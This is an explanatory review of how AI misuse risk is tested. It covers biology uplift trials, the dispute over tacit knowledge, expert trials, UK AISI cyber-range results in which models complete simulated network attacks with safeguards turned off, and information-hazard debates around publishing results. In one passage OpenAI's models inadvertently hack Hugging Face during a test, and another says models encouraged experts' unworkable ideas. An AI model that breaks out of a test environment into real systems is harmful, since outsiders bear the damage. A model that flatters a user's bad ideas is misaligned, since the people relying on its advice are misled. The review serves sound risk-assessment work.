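Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models of 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes. They also cope much better than the mid-2025 models with badly written questions, the kind a novice is likely to ask. The team concluded that a new trial might find more uplift. Torres had told *The Economist* in May that newer models seemed less likely to invent plausible but wrong answers.

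Other evidence suggests that many mistakes remain. *Bio hazards* reports that Anthropic compared experts with doctorates who used its models to others who had only the internet. The experts with AI worked much faster and wrote better laboratory instructions, but all of the instructions contained errors that would have made them fail. The models also tended to encourage experts who proposed unworkable ideas. The article appeared in May, and Anthropic has since released stronger models.

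The more recent *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested a different skill, choosing the next experiment. It gave AI agents the records of 20 real projects in drug discovery and genomics, up to the point where the laboratory had to make that choice. Graders compared each agent's choice with the laboratory's, using 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one.

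That score may understate the agents' ability, because a sensible choice would lose marks if it differed from the laboratory's. Reilly and colleagues also found that agents often showed they had the necessary knowledge once they were given a one-sentence hint. An expert could supply such a hint, but a novice usually could not. So newer models may have stopped making particular errors and still be unreliable guides for someone who can't tell when an experiment is going wrong.

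### How much the users were to blame

Over eight weeks, the text that people in the trial's AI group exchanged with the models ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models process). If poor use were the main problem, the heavier users should have done better. Only cell culture had enough successes to check this. Hong and colleagues estimated that heavier use raised the odds of success in that task by 39%, but the confidence interval ran from a 29% reduction to almost a tripling.

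This is weak evidence against the explanation. People who were struggling may have asked more questions, which would hide any benefit, and the amount of text doesn't measure how good the questions were. Previous experience with AI made no statistically significant difference to how much AI helped, but that analysis was also too small to rule out a difference.

Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial, argued in his account for METR that laboratory trials may underestimate what a model can do outside the laboratory, because many participants are slow to learn how to use it and other companies may need months to build tools that make it more useful. Four hours of training may not have been enough to show what a practised user could achieve.

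Bad advice from a model is hard to separate from poor use of it, since a vague question often produces a wrong answer. If newer models cope better with vague questions, as Rodriguez and colleagues found, novices could benefit without getting better at using them.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

The argument that practical skill is the real barrier comes mainly from scholars of past weapons programmes. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University conducted oral histories of Cold War programmes. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she argues that since the 1980s people have predicted that each new technology would make biological weapons easy for amateurs, and have repeatedly overestimated what written information can do.

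Her main example is a Soviet factory in Kazakhstan that had to produce a weapon designed at a Russian institute. The staff received detailed instructions and samples but could not make the weapon until the designers came to work beside them. They also had to adapt the process to the new site, and the whole effort took five years. If professionals with good instructions needed that much help, an amateur with AI-written instructions should find the work far harder.

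Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also argues that tacit knowledge is more than a list of laboratory tips that AI could write down. Some of it belongs to individuals, who may not realize they are doing something important. Some exists only in a team that has worked together, and some in the way an organization runs. Even perfect instructions would therefore not be enough. She adds that most assessments examine only the early stages of a programme, but the later stages, which turn a biological agent into a weapon, need different skills.

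In an article for Centrum Balticum, a Finnish research centre, Kathleen Vogel of Arizona State University describes AI-assisted biological weapons as a possible concern that "remains distant". The article is mostly about using AI to detect weapons programmes. Vogel doubts that AI can assess the tacit knowledge involved in weapons work, which mattered in past programmes, because AI works only with information that people can record as data. She sat on the advisory board of the Active Site trial, so its designers had access to her view.

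In SecureBio's October 2026 reply, *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue that the term "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills that differ greatly in difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques within days under supervision or weeks alone, while diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier but argue that a dangerous outcome often doesn't require it.

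American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and 7,500 students enter an international competition in engineering biology each year, so basic skills are common. But most of these people had teachers, equipment and colleagues, so the figures are weaker evidence about what somebody could do alone and in secret.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also warn that relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work to build an explosive. His case shows that a determined person can learn difficult practical work for a violent purpose. But it involved chemistry rather than biology, and we can't tell from one success how many others tried and failed.

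The two sides are partly addressing different questions. Jia and colleagues ask whether a novice can learn to carry out laboratory procedures, whereas Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asks whether a group can complete a whole weapons programme. A Soviet factory had to produce in quantity, so its difficulties don't show that a novice can't do small-scale work, and success at small-scale work wouldn't show that a novice could produce a weapon.

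The Active Site trial partly supports both sides on laboratory work. The high success rate at cell culture without AI supports Jia and colleagues. The low completion rate for the core tasks supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, but less strongly than it first appeared, because the recount showed that bad planning accounts for some of the failures.

### What a repeat of the trial would settle

Repeating the study with newer models, the same tasks and similar participants could distinguish between these explanations. If novices planned correctly and still failed, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's position would be much stronger. If many more of them finished, it would be hard to argue that practical skill had been the main obstacle in 2025. A higher completion rate would not show whether the advice or the users had improved, because the public has had another year to practise with AI. Transcripts and notebooks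 could help to distinguish the two.

A repeat study would still need its own control group, because the 2025 baseline rests on only five successes and new participants might differ from the earlier ones in ways unrelated to AI.

A trial's size also limits which effects it can detect. METR gives a gain of 15 percentage points as an example of a result that would change the assessment of risk. A repeat as large as the original trial would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a gain of that size. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects a much smaller gain. The middle half of its forecasts for the AI group's success rate ranges from 6% to 7.5% for a repeat in 2026 and from 8% to 15% for one in 2030. If the true rates were 6.6% without AI and 11% with it, the trial would need about 500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

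Active Site has committed to repeating the study, and *Bio hazards* reported in May that the group had scheduled a follow-up trial for later in 2026.

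## Whom to test, and how long a result holds

The Active Site trial tested beginners with models from a single summer. Some researchers think beginners are the wrong people to study. Others point out that developers had released stronger models before the results came out. The complaints are connected, because trained people may benefit from a new model before beginners do, and a trial with trained people is even harder to arrange in time.

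### The case for each group

Novices far outnumber experts. If one adult in a million wanted to kill as many people as possible, a country with 50 million adults would have about 50 such people. If the same country had 50,000 biologists with doctorates, the chance that any of them was among the 50 would be only about 5%. Some trained people could also do serious harm without AI, so a model would add little to the danger they already pose.

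A trained person, however, may lack only one piece of knowledge and succeed once a model supplies it, whereas a novice needs help with everything. Past attackers were often trained, too. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, also had trained scientists, although its attempts at biological weapons failed.

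People who favour testing experts also argue that it gives early warning. If experts gain before novices do, the danger from experts will already have been growing by the time a trial detects any uplift among novices. But the evidence that experts gain first is mixed. Experts seemed to gain more than students in OpenAI's 2024 trial, while several specialists who tested Claude Mythos Preview for Anthropic concluded that it helped most where the user knew least. One of them cautioned that people may simply miss a model's errors outside their own field.

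A trial can detect AI's effect with fewer participants if they are trained. Suppose 1,000 novices and ten experts attempt an attack, and AI doubles the success rate in both groups, from 0.1% to 0.2% for novices and from 10% to 20% for experts. Each group then produces one extra success on average, so AI adds the same danger through both. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, a trial would need about 200 experts with AI and 200 without it, or more than 23,000 novices with AI and as many without it.

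### Anthropic's trials with biologists

Nobody has run an expert trial anywhere near that size. In 2025 Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates to write complete instructions for a difficult virology procedure. The 10 who had Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as the 11 who had only the internet.

The company reported a similar trial in April 2026, in the system card (the safety report published with a model) for Claude Mythos Preview. The participants had doctorates but no expertise in biological weapons or defence against them, and the model had its safeguards removed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 12 people with Mythos Preview averaged 0.64 and the six with only the internet averaged 0.37. Anthropic said the group with the model did significantly better.

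The ratio between those scores is about 1.7, lower than in the earlier trial, although Mythos Preview is the stronger model. The lower ratio doesn't show that biologists gained less from it, because each ratio depends on its own control group, and one person makes up a sixth of a group of six. Participants in both trials had 16 hours for the task, but they could spread those hours over four days in 2025 and only three in 2026.

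A score of 0.64 is also further from success than it sounds, because graders checked each set of instructions for 18 critical mistakes, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail.

| Who wrote the instructions | Number | Average critical mistakes, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
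| Claude Mythos Preview alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

No participant produced complete instructions, and even the best contained two critical mistakes. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 critical mistakes per plan notable. If the 18 possible mistakes were independent and equally common, fewer than 1% of plans would avoid all of them at an average of 4.3, and about 15% would at an average of 1.8. The average would therefore cross Anthropic's threshold well before most plans worked on paper. Anthropic adds that even with perfect instructions, a large gap would remain between the plan and its execution.

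The biologists with Mythos Preview did about as well as the model alone. This is some evidence against the idea that trained people benefit most because they can catch a model's errors, at least outside their own specialty. It also suggests that the model's limits held the participants back more than poor use of it did. But with 12 people and five runs, the comparison could easily miss a moderate difference.

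In a separate trial, Anthropic gave ten biologists with doctorates up to 16 hours to plan a catastrophic biological attack with Mythos Preview. Outside graders judged that no plan had both benefited greatly from the model and was likely to succeed, and they considered the results similar to those with earlier models. The trial had no control group, so the graders had to estimate how much the model had contributed.

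Specialists produced better plans than the biologists, but less of the credit belonged to the model. Anthropic also had more than a dozen experts in virology or weapons defence work with the model, and most of them reached a plan that they thought had only narrow gaps. But Anthropic assumes that such experts can find a credible route without AI, so it paid more attention to how much they thought the model had helped. Their median rating was 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two biology experts gave it a 3, and nobody gave it a 4.

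The right participants depend on the scenario. Anthropic's lower threshold concerns people with basic technical training who want to make a known weapon, and its higher one concerns expert teams who want to make a new one. A biologist with a doctorate matches neither description well. If such biologists can't write workable instructions with a model's help, people with less training probably can't either, so the biologists' failure suggests that the model doesn't reach the lower threshold. Their success would be harder to interpret, because people with less training might still fail.

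In June 2026 Anthropic concluded that its next model of this class, Claude Mythos 5, had not crossed the higher threshold either, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. The company thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

### Nobody has tested experts in the laboratory

All of these trials ended with a written plan. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a trial that compares trained biologists with and without AI in a wet lab. Anthropic says it is supporting longer studies of tacit knowledge and laboratory skill, but it doesn't say whether those studies will include experts.

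Righetti, writing for METR, explained why trials with experts are harder to run than trials with novices. Teams of experts are harder to recruit. Researchers can check whether somebody has completed an established procedure, but success in new research is hard to define, and studying dangerous research requires closer oversight. He wants researchers to start piloting expert trials now, since the first designs will probably need revision.

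Experts also differ more from one another than novices do. One biologist may have three years of experience and another 20, so two small groups can easily end up unequal by chance. A crossover trial reduces this problem by having each person do some tasks with AI and others without it, as ten of the novices did in Zhang and colleagues' study. Researchers can then compare each person's results with and without AI. The tasks need to be equally difficult, though, and participants may use what they learned from the AI on later tasks without it.

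### From a weak network to a hardened one

Tests without human participants are easier to repeat, so they show more clearly how quickly results go out of date. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, places models in cyber ranges and measures how far they get without human help.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

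The range had no active defenders, lacked common defensive tools, and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. It also predicted that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they could not be used to distinguish between the best models.

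| Published in 2026 | Model | Range | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview, early version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Spring | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Spring | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
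| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of these simulations. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI took this as a sign that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that in the retest of Mythos Preview, a newer version also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system that the earlier version had failed to complete.

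The rise from three successes to six on the first range is weak evidence by itself. If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time. The three successes on a range that no model had solved before are more persuasive.

By December AISI had built harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run. An unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated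 $50 in computing.

With 12 successes in 12 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate runs from about 74% to 100%. But that rate applies to the test's conditions. AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result does not show what a member of the public could do with them. No security team was watching the network, and Thesis9 notes that a setup error gave the model a head start. The error may have made the range easier than AISI intended, but it can't explain why the newer models succeeded where GPT-5.6 Sol failed if Sol had the same head start.

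AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin (2026) in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. It had underestimated the pace before. AISI tracks the length of the longest hacking tasks that models can complete at least 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend too, although AISI could not tell whether they marked a new trend or a single jump, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

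A result can become outdated even when the model stays the same. In September 2026 the security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra and found large gains over GPT-5.6 Sol, but no successful attacks on fully hardened targets (*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*). In December AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra had solved a hardened range every time. The difference may be due to what each organization means by "hardened", the head start, or the time allowed. Whatever the reason, the September result applied to one set of targets and was not a general limit on the model.

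### How large the jump in April was

Anthropic thought Mythos Preview was so good at hacking that it initially gave the model only to selected organizations, in a programme to secure important software. Sceptics suspected that its abilities were exaggerated, partly because GPT-5.5 seemed about as good. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence and considered the ability to find software flaws separately from the ability to exploit known ones.

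Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval three to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (one to five months). The intervals overlap, but Epoch AI also had results from Anthropic's own tests, in which Mythos Preview often succeeded at a kind of exploitation that earlier models rarely managed.

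The sceptics were partly right, because testers had run some of the benchmarks they relied on with an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5. But some of the benchmarks were also close to saturated, and the selected organizations received a much stronger version of the model. A result can therefore be out of date on the day it is published, and readers may not notice if the report gives only the model's name.

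The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 notable organizations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for this work, so people were also searching much harder. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

Curl, a widely used piece of software, provided a tougher comparison because its maintainers had already searched the code with several AI tools before they received results from Mythos Preview. The model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than the earlier tools had. Curl is only one program, and an unusually well-checked one, but this comparison separates the new model's contribution from that of AI in general, which the totals for the 21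 organizations cannot do. Epoch AI concluded that the model's main advantages in this area were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws mattered.

### Real attacks caught up within months

Field results can go out of date just as quickly. According to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), software makers were releasing security fixes at record rates in September 2026, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. A sceptic could reasonably have cited this as evidence that tests on simulated networks exaggerated the danger.

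Two months later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). This is consistent with the earlier statement, which was about cyberattacks in general. The NCSC also said that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that their tools gave them no new capabilities. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. The field evidence therefore supports part of the scenario, but it doesn't show that criminals can do what the Astra models did on AISI's range.

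After AISI published the December result, the NCSC warned that risk analyses from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date, according to fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*.

### Trials twice a year

Trials with people can't keep up with this pace. The results of the Active Site trial came out about six months after its last session. At the rate AISI estimated in February, the length of hacking task that models could handle would have grown about 2.4-fold in that time. Progress in biology may be slower or faster.

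Righetti proposes running two trials a year and using benchmarks in between. Each trial would also check whether the benchmark scores still corresponded to what people could do. AI companies could share the cost, or government institutes could run the trials. If constant evidence were needed for a period, researchers could keep one trial going and recruit new participants as new models came out.

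He points out that one trial can cover several models, because adding a model is straightforward once the participants are in place. But each model still needs a large enough group of participants. If Active Site's 153 participants had been split among three models and a control group, each group would have had about 38 people, half as many as in the actual trial. Even the actual trial was too small to detect a doubling reliably.

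Benchmarks also go out of date. Much of their value lay in showing that models were worse than experts, and METR notes that models now overtake experts on most benchmarks within months. Developers therefore have to keep paying for new ones, which narrows the cost gap between benchmarks and trials.

Models that anyone can download make the months between trials riskier. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI's tests suggest these models are now four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months in 2025. If trials are six months apart, a downloadable model might match a closed one before the next trial shows that the closed one is dangerous. AISI cautions that its estimate does not predict how soon downloadable models will match the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

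### When an old null result still helps

A null result applies to later models only if the reason for it still holds. A lack of manual skill would persist through many model releases, but Rodriguez and colleagues' recount suggests that bad advice was also a substantial part of the problem in the Active Site trial. The trial is therefore weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

The trial is better evidence about weaker models that people still use. A downloadable model that has only just caught up with the leading models of 2025 will probably not help novices much more than those models did, unless somebody has trained it further for biology. The developers had switched off their safety classifiers for the trial, which makes the comparison fairer, since people can remove the safeguards from a downloadable model.

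An old trial can also help researchers interpret new test scores. The mid-2025 models scored high, but novices who used them showed no clear gain in the laboratory, so a somewhat higher score on the same questions is a poor reason to expect many more novices to succeed.

Positive results generally hold longer than negative ones. Once one model has broken into a certain kind of network, stronger models can probably do it too, whereas a failure may hold only until the next model is released. But a positive result can also expire if defenders fix the weaknesses the model exploited, as a real company can by installing the latest security updates. AISI's ranges, by contrast, stay the same until somebody rebuilds them.

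## Whether testing and publishing add to the danger

Defenders can fix a weakness only if they know about it, but attackers may learn about it from a published test result too. A test can also do harm before anyone publishes the result. Researchers therefore have to decide whether to run a test, how much of the result to share, and with whom.

### How true information can do harm

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard in *Information Hazards* (2011) as a risk that spreading true information may cause harm or help somebody cause it. Several of his categories apply to misuse tests. Specific data, such as a blueprint for a bomb, can be dangerous. So can a general idea, because a capable person who learns that something is possible may be able to work out the details alone. Drawing attention to public information can also make it more dangerous. Attackers have to search among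 countless ways to do harm, so a test that singles out a good one shortens the search.

Publishing alarming results can add to the danger even when the information is already public, which weakens a common defence of publishing them. The chatbots' worst replies in RAND's trial mostly matched what was on the internet, but a published list of them would still have shown readers what to look for.

Attention to biological weapons has encouraged weapons programmes before. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) reports that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own biological programme. Japan had earlier inferred from the public renunciation of biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol that Western powers thought such weapons were useful. A warning about AI and biological weapons could have the same effect, even if the test behind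 it found no uplift.

Lewis and colleagues compare a dangerous project to a puzzle in which the hardest piece to find is the most hazardous to publish. A detailed uplift trial records where people get stuck, so an attacker could learn from its logs which problem to solve next, whether or not the AI helped anyone.

The danger also depends on who the attackers are. A few sophisticated attackers would probably discover an easy fact for themselves, so publishing it gives them little. But if there are many unsophisticated attackers, most of them may be unable to work it out alone. Scenarios about novices assume unsophisticated attackers, so researchers testing these scenarios have more reason to be careful about simple details.

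Tests can also leave dangerous material behind. Amazon's trial produced hundreds of weapons plans and expert scores that showed which were best. Anthropic removed the safeguards from Claude Mythos Preview for its trial with biologists. A thief could use such files or models even if nobody had published anything about them. Bostrom notes that one response to a hazard is to invest less in discovering the information, and Lewis and colleagues want researchers to consider the risk before they start work.

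These arguments show how a test could help an attacker, but they don't establish how often this happens. Bostrom catalogued the hazards without trying to estimate how common or serious they are. He also thinks the best response in many cases is to carry on as though the hazard did not exist, because ignorance is often more dangerous than knowledge.

### Tests that reached real systems

A hacking test can harm outsiders directly if the model gets beyond the simulated network, as happened in several cyber evaluations in 2026. In July of that year, OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). OpenAI later acknowledged that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the breach.

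Keeping the results secret would not have protected Hugging Face, because the test itself did the harm. Publishing what went wrong can help other testers avoid the same mistake. The incident is a reason to isolate and supervise tests better, and to weigh the risk to outsiders before a test begins, but not to keep the results secret.

### Why secrecy can backfire

In 2013, researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralize. They withheld its genetic sequence, and the journal agreed because no treatment existed. Other laboratories later examined the bacterium that made the toxin, and their results contradicted the original findings about both the toxin's sequence and its resistance to antitoxins. Lewis and colleagues conclude that too much caution can make it harder to assess a risk. The secrecy had limited how many groups could develop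 a treatment or discover that the danger had been exaggerated.

The same could happen with a secret AI test. If a developer announces that its model gives novices a large advantage but outsiders can't examine the trial, governments may spend years defending against a threat that the trial overstated. A mistaken reassurance would be just as hard to correct.

Secrecy can also cause accidents. In 2001 Australian researchers published an experiment that made a mouse virus more dangerous, and critics feared somebody might apply the finding to smallpox. The Australian government judged publication safer, largely because another group might otherwise create a much more dangerous virus without realizing it. Some experts later credited the paper with prompting work on smallpox drugs, while others still thought it should not have been published.

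Bostrom adds the political objection that restrictions on information have often served special interests, and that outsiders have reason to be sceptical when insiders say their work must stay private. AI developers may have sound security reasons for withholding a result, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer is protecting security or avoiding embarrassment.

Trying to suppress information late is often worse than publishing it or keeping quiet from the start. A public dispute over whether a paper should appear shows attackers which findings experts fear most. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller in the 1980s after the British government tried to ban it.

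The two sides agree on more than it seems. Lewis and colleagues argue that people should usually be cautious when a hazard is uncertain, because underestimating a danger does more harm than overestimating it. But they also infer that information that reduces the uncertainty is very valuable, and a good misuse test produces such information. In practice, the two sides disagree about who should see the details and when.

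### Toxic molecules that nobody made

In 2022 Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and two co-authors published a commentary on how people could misuse drug-discovery AI. A Swiss government conference on chemical and biological threats had invited Ekins's company to speak on the subject, which its staff had never considered. Their software proposed thousands of molecules and predicted that some would be more toxic than known chemical weapons.

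According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the company's researchers became uneasy and stopped there, without making or testing any of the substances. They withheld details of their approach from readers but let the journal's reviewers see them. Ekins's slides for a later talk, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, add that the Swiss institute behind the conference approved the text before submission. The editor and reviewers then cut further details.

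The commentary attracted the attention its authors wanted. The White House and international arms-control bodies invited them to speak, and Ekins lists more than a dozen news outlets that covered the work. But news coverage can also reach people who might copy the idea. Ekins now asks of his own paper, "should it have even happened?", and recommends weighing benefits against risks before such a project begins.

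The bioethicist Paul Root Wolpe told Scientific American that the researchers were right to stop once they had demonstrated a potential threat. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that they had not shown that the software could readily lead to a weapon, so new rules might be premature. Both can be right. The 2026 review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* says the work showed how easily somebody could turn drug-design software to a harmful purpose, but not that any particular molecule was toxic. Testing a molecule's toxicity would have required making what might be a chemical weapon.

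### A repair before publication

Companies that make synthetic DNA screen their orders for dangerous sequences. In a computer simulation, researchers from Microsoft and other organizations found a weakness in this screening. Microsoft reports that the team then worked discreetly for ten months on a fix, which it distributed to DNA companies worldwide. Their paper appeared in *Science* in October 2025. *The Paraphrase Project*, a summary of the paper by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), says that the team tested and improved the screening with four DNA companies.

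*Science* rejected the first version of the paper because its description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study, according to The Tech (2025), a student newspaper at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Eric Horvitz, who led the project at Microsoft, was not surprised, since the researchers were trying to prevent attackers from reproducing it.

Their solution was tiered access. A non-profit called IBBIS stores the sensitive data and software and decides how much to share with each person. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the company gave IBBIS an endowment so that the arrangement can continue indefinitely. Without lasting funds, researchers might lose access to the evidence once the original team moved on. Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading scientific journal had formally endorsed tiered access to manage an information hazard.

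This case was easier than most because a repair existed, and each company that installed it reduced what an attacker could gain from the paper. A study of how much AI helps novices with biology usually has no such repair, so waiting ten months would not make its details much safer. Tiered access also requires a private organization to decide who counts as a legitimate researcher, and a wrong decision could block a useful check or help an attacker.

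### Weaknesses that outsiders cannot inspect

In early December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI on weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The companies reported them to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers.

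The statement does not name any of the affected algorithms. The companies are also withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and have restricted access to the findings. They defend the testing by arguing that they need to know what a model can do before releasing it, and that early discovery gives defenders time. Both companies plan to move their own systems to the newer standards by mid-2027, several years sooner than they had intended.

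Defenders can act on this advice without knowing the details, because a replacement already exists. But an organization that can't replace everything at once would want to know which of its systems are most exposed. Outsiders also have to take the reassurance on trust. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets before the companies and the government tried to calm fears. Bostrom anticipated that partial information can cause the danger, in which case releasing more may be the remedy.

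Anthropic has been more open about weaknesses that put no working systems at risk. In July 2026 it described two attacks in detail, one on a proposed digital signature scheme and one on a weakened version of a common cipher, and said neither affected systems in use. On November 30 it published further findings on a type of cryptography meant to resist quantum computers. An attack based on these findings would need quantum computers far beyond any that exist.

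A day before the joint statement, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure and closer coordination with security agencies when a finding threatens systems in use, because defenders need time (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). But she opposed slowing legitimate research, since nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of companies. People trust a cipher because many experts have tried to break it and failed.

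Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field, though the argument does not depend on it. The argument fits cryptography better than biology. If AI breaks a cipher, engineers can switch to another, and anyone with the code can verify some attacks by running it. Nobody can replace the human body, and verifying a biological attack would mean carrying it out.

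| Case | What the public learned | What the researchers withheld | Who else saw or assessed the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-discovery commentary, 2022 | Software could propose molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic | Details of the approach | The Swiss institute and the journal's reviewers |
| DNA-screening paper, 2025 | Screening had a weakness, and a repair was available | Sensitive data and software | DNA companies, then applicants whom IBBIS approves |
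| Cryptography statement, 2026 | Some widely used cryptography has weaknesses | The algorithms, methods and exact dates | The US government |

The DNA-screening paper offers the best balance of the three, because defenders received help first and independent researchers can still apply to check the work. The cryptography statement is the hardest to check, but it is only days old, and the companies could release more once others have replaced the vulnerable systems.

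### Which methods reveal the most

Methods for testing misuse scenarios differ in how much they would reveal if researchers published everything. The approximate ranking below runs from least to most hazardous.

| Method | What a full account would reveal |
|---|---|
| Forecasts and aggregate counts | Probabilities and totals |
| Benchmarks | Scores, which reveal little, and questions with answers, which may reveal more |
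| Persuasion and phishing experiments | Which kinds of message work best |
| Accounts of real attacks | Techniques that some attackers already use |
| Red-team transcripts and cyber-range logs | Harmful answers, or attacks that worked in a test |
| Written plans graded by experts | Whole plans and a judgement of which are best |
| Physical trials of a dangerous task | Methods that work, and the dangerous material itself |

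Even a forecast can draw attention to a threat, and a forecast that breaks a scenario into factors may show which obstacle matters most. The findings of a persuasion experiment couldn't be used to kill thousands of people, but a propagandist can apply them the same day without a laboratory or training.

The danger of a test depends more on the task than on the method. A laboratory trial with harmless stand-in tasks is much safer than its place in the table suggests, and Active Site could publish its success rates without giving anyone a weapon. Amazon likewise reported how its groups compared without publishing their plans. But the most hazardous tests would often provide the strongest evidence. Forecasts are safe to publish partly because nobody has to carry out an attack to make one.

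### What redaction costs the reader

Researchers can report the number of participants, how they were assigned to groups, the time limit, the state of the model's safeguards and the spread of scores without revealing how to build a weapon. These details are enough for readers to judge whether the comparison was fair and whether the study was large enough to detect an effect.

Keeping a task secret weakens construct validity most, because readers can't tell whether the task measured what the scenario is about. If people with a model score twice as high on an undisclosed weapons task as people without one, they may have gained a rare skill or only found textbook facts faster. The STREAM standard allows a statement from an independent body that has seen the task. This can partly make up for the missing details, but readers then have to trust that body's judgement.

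Redaction also hides mistakes. Rodriguez and colleagues could correct the coding of the Active Site trial only because they had the laboratory notebooks. A reader with only the published totals could not have noticed the problem.

Some studies are never published. Of the 16 that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners, three were unlikely to be published because of commercial or security concerns. Suppose that five of the 16 had found a large uplift. If the three unpublished studies were among those five, only two of the 13 published studies (15%) would show a large uplift, compared with five of all 16 (31%). If none of the three had found a large uplift, the published share would be five out of 13 (38%), which would exaggerate the danger. A public register that listed every study, even without its results, would at least show how many were missing.

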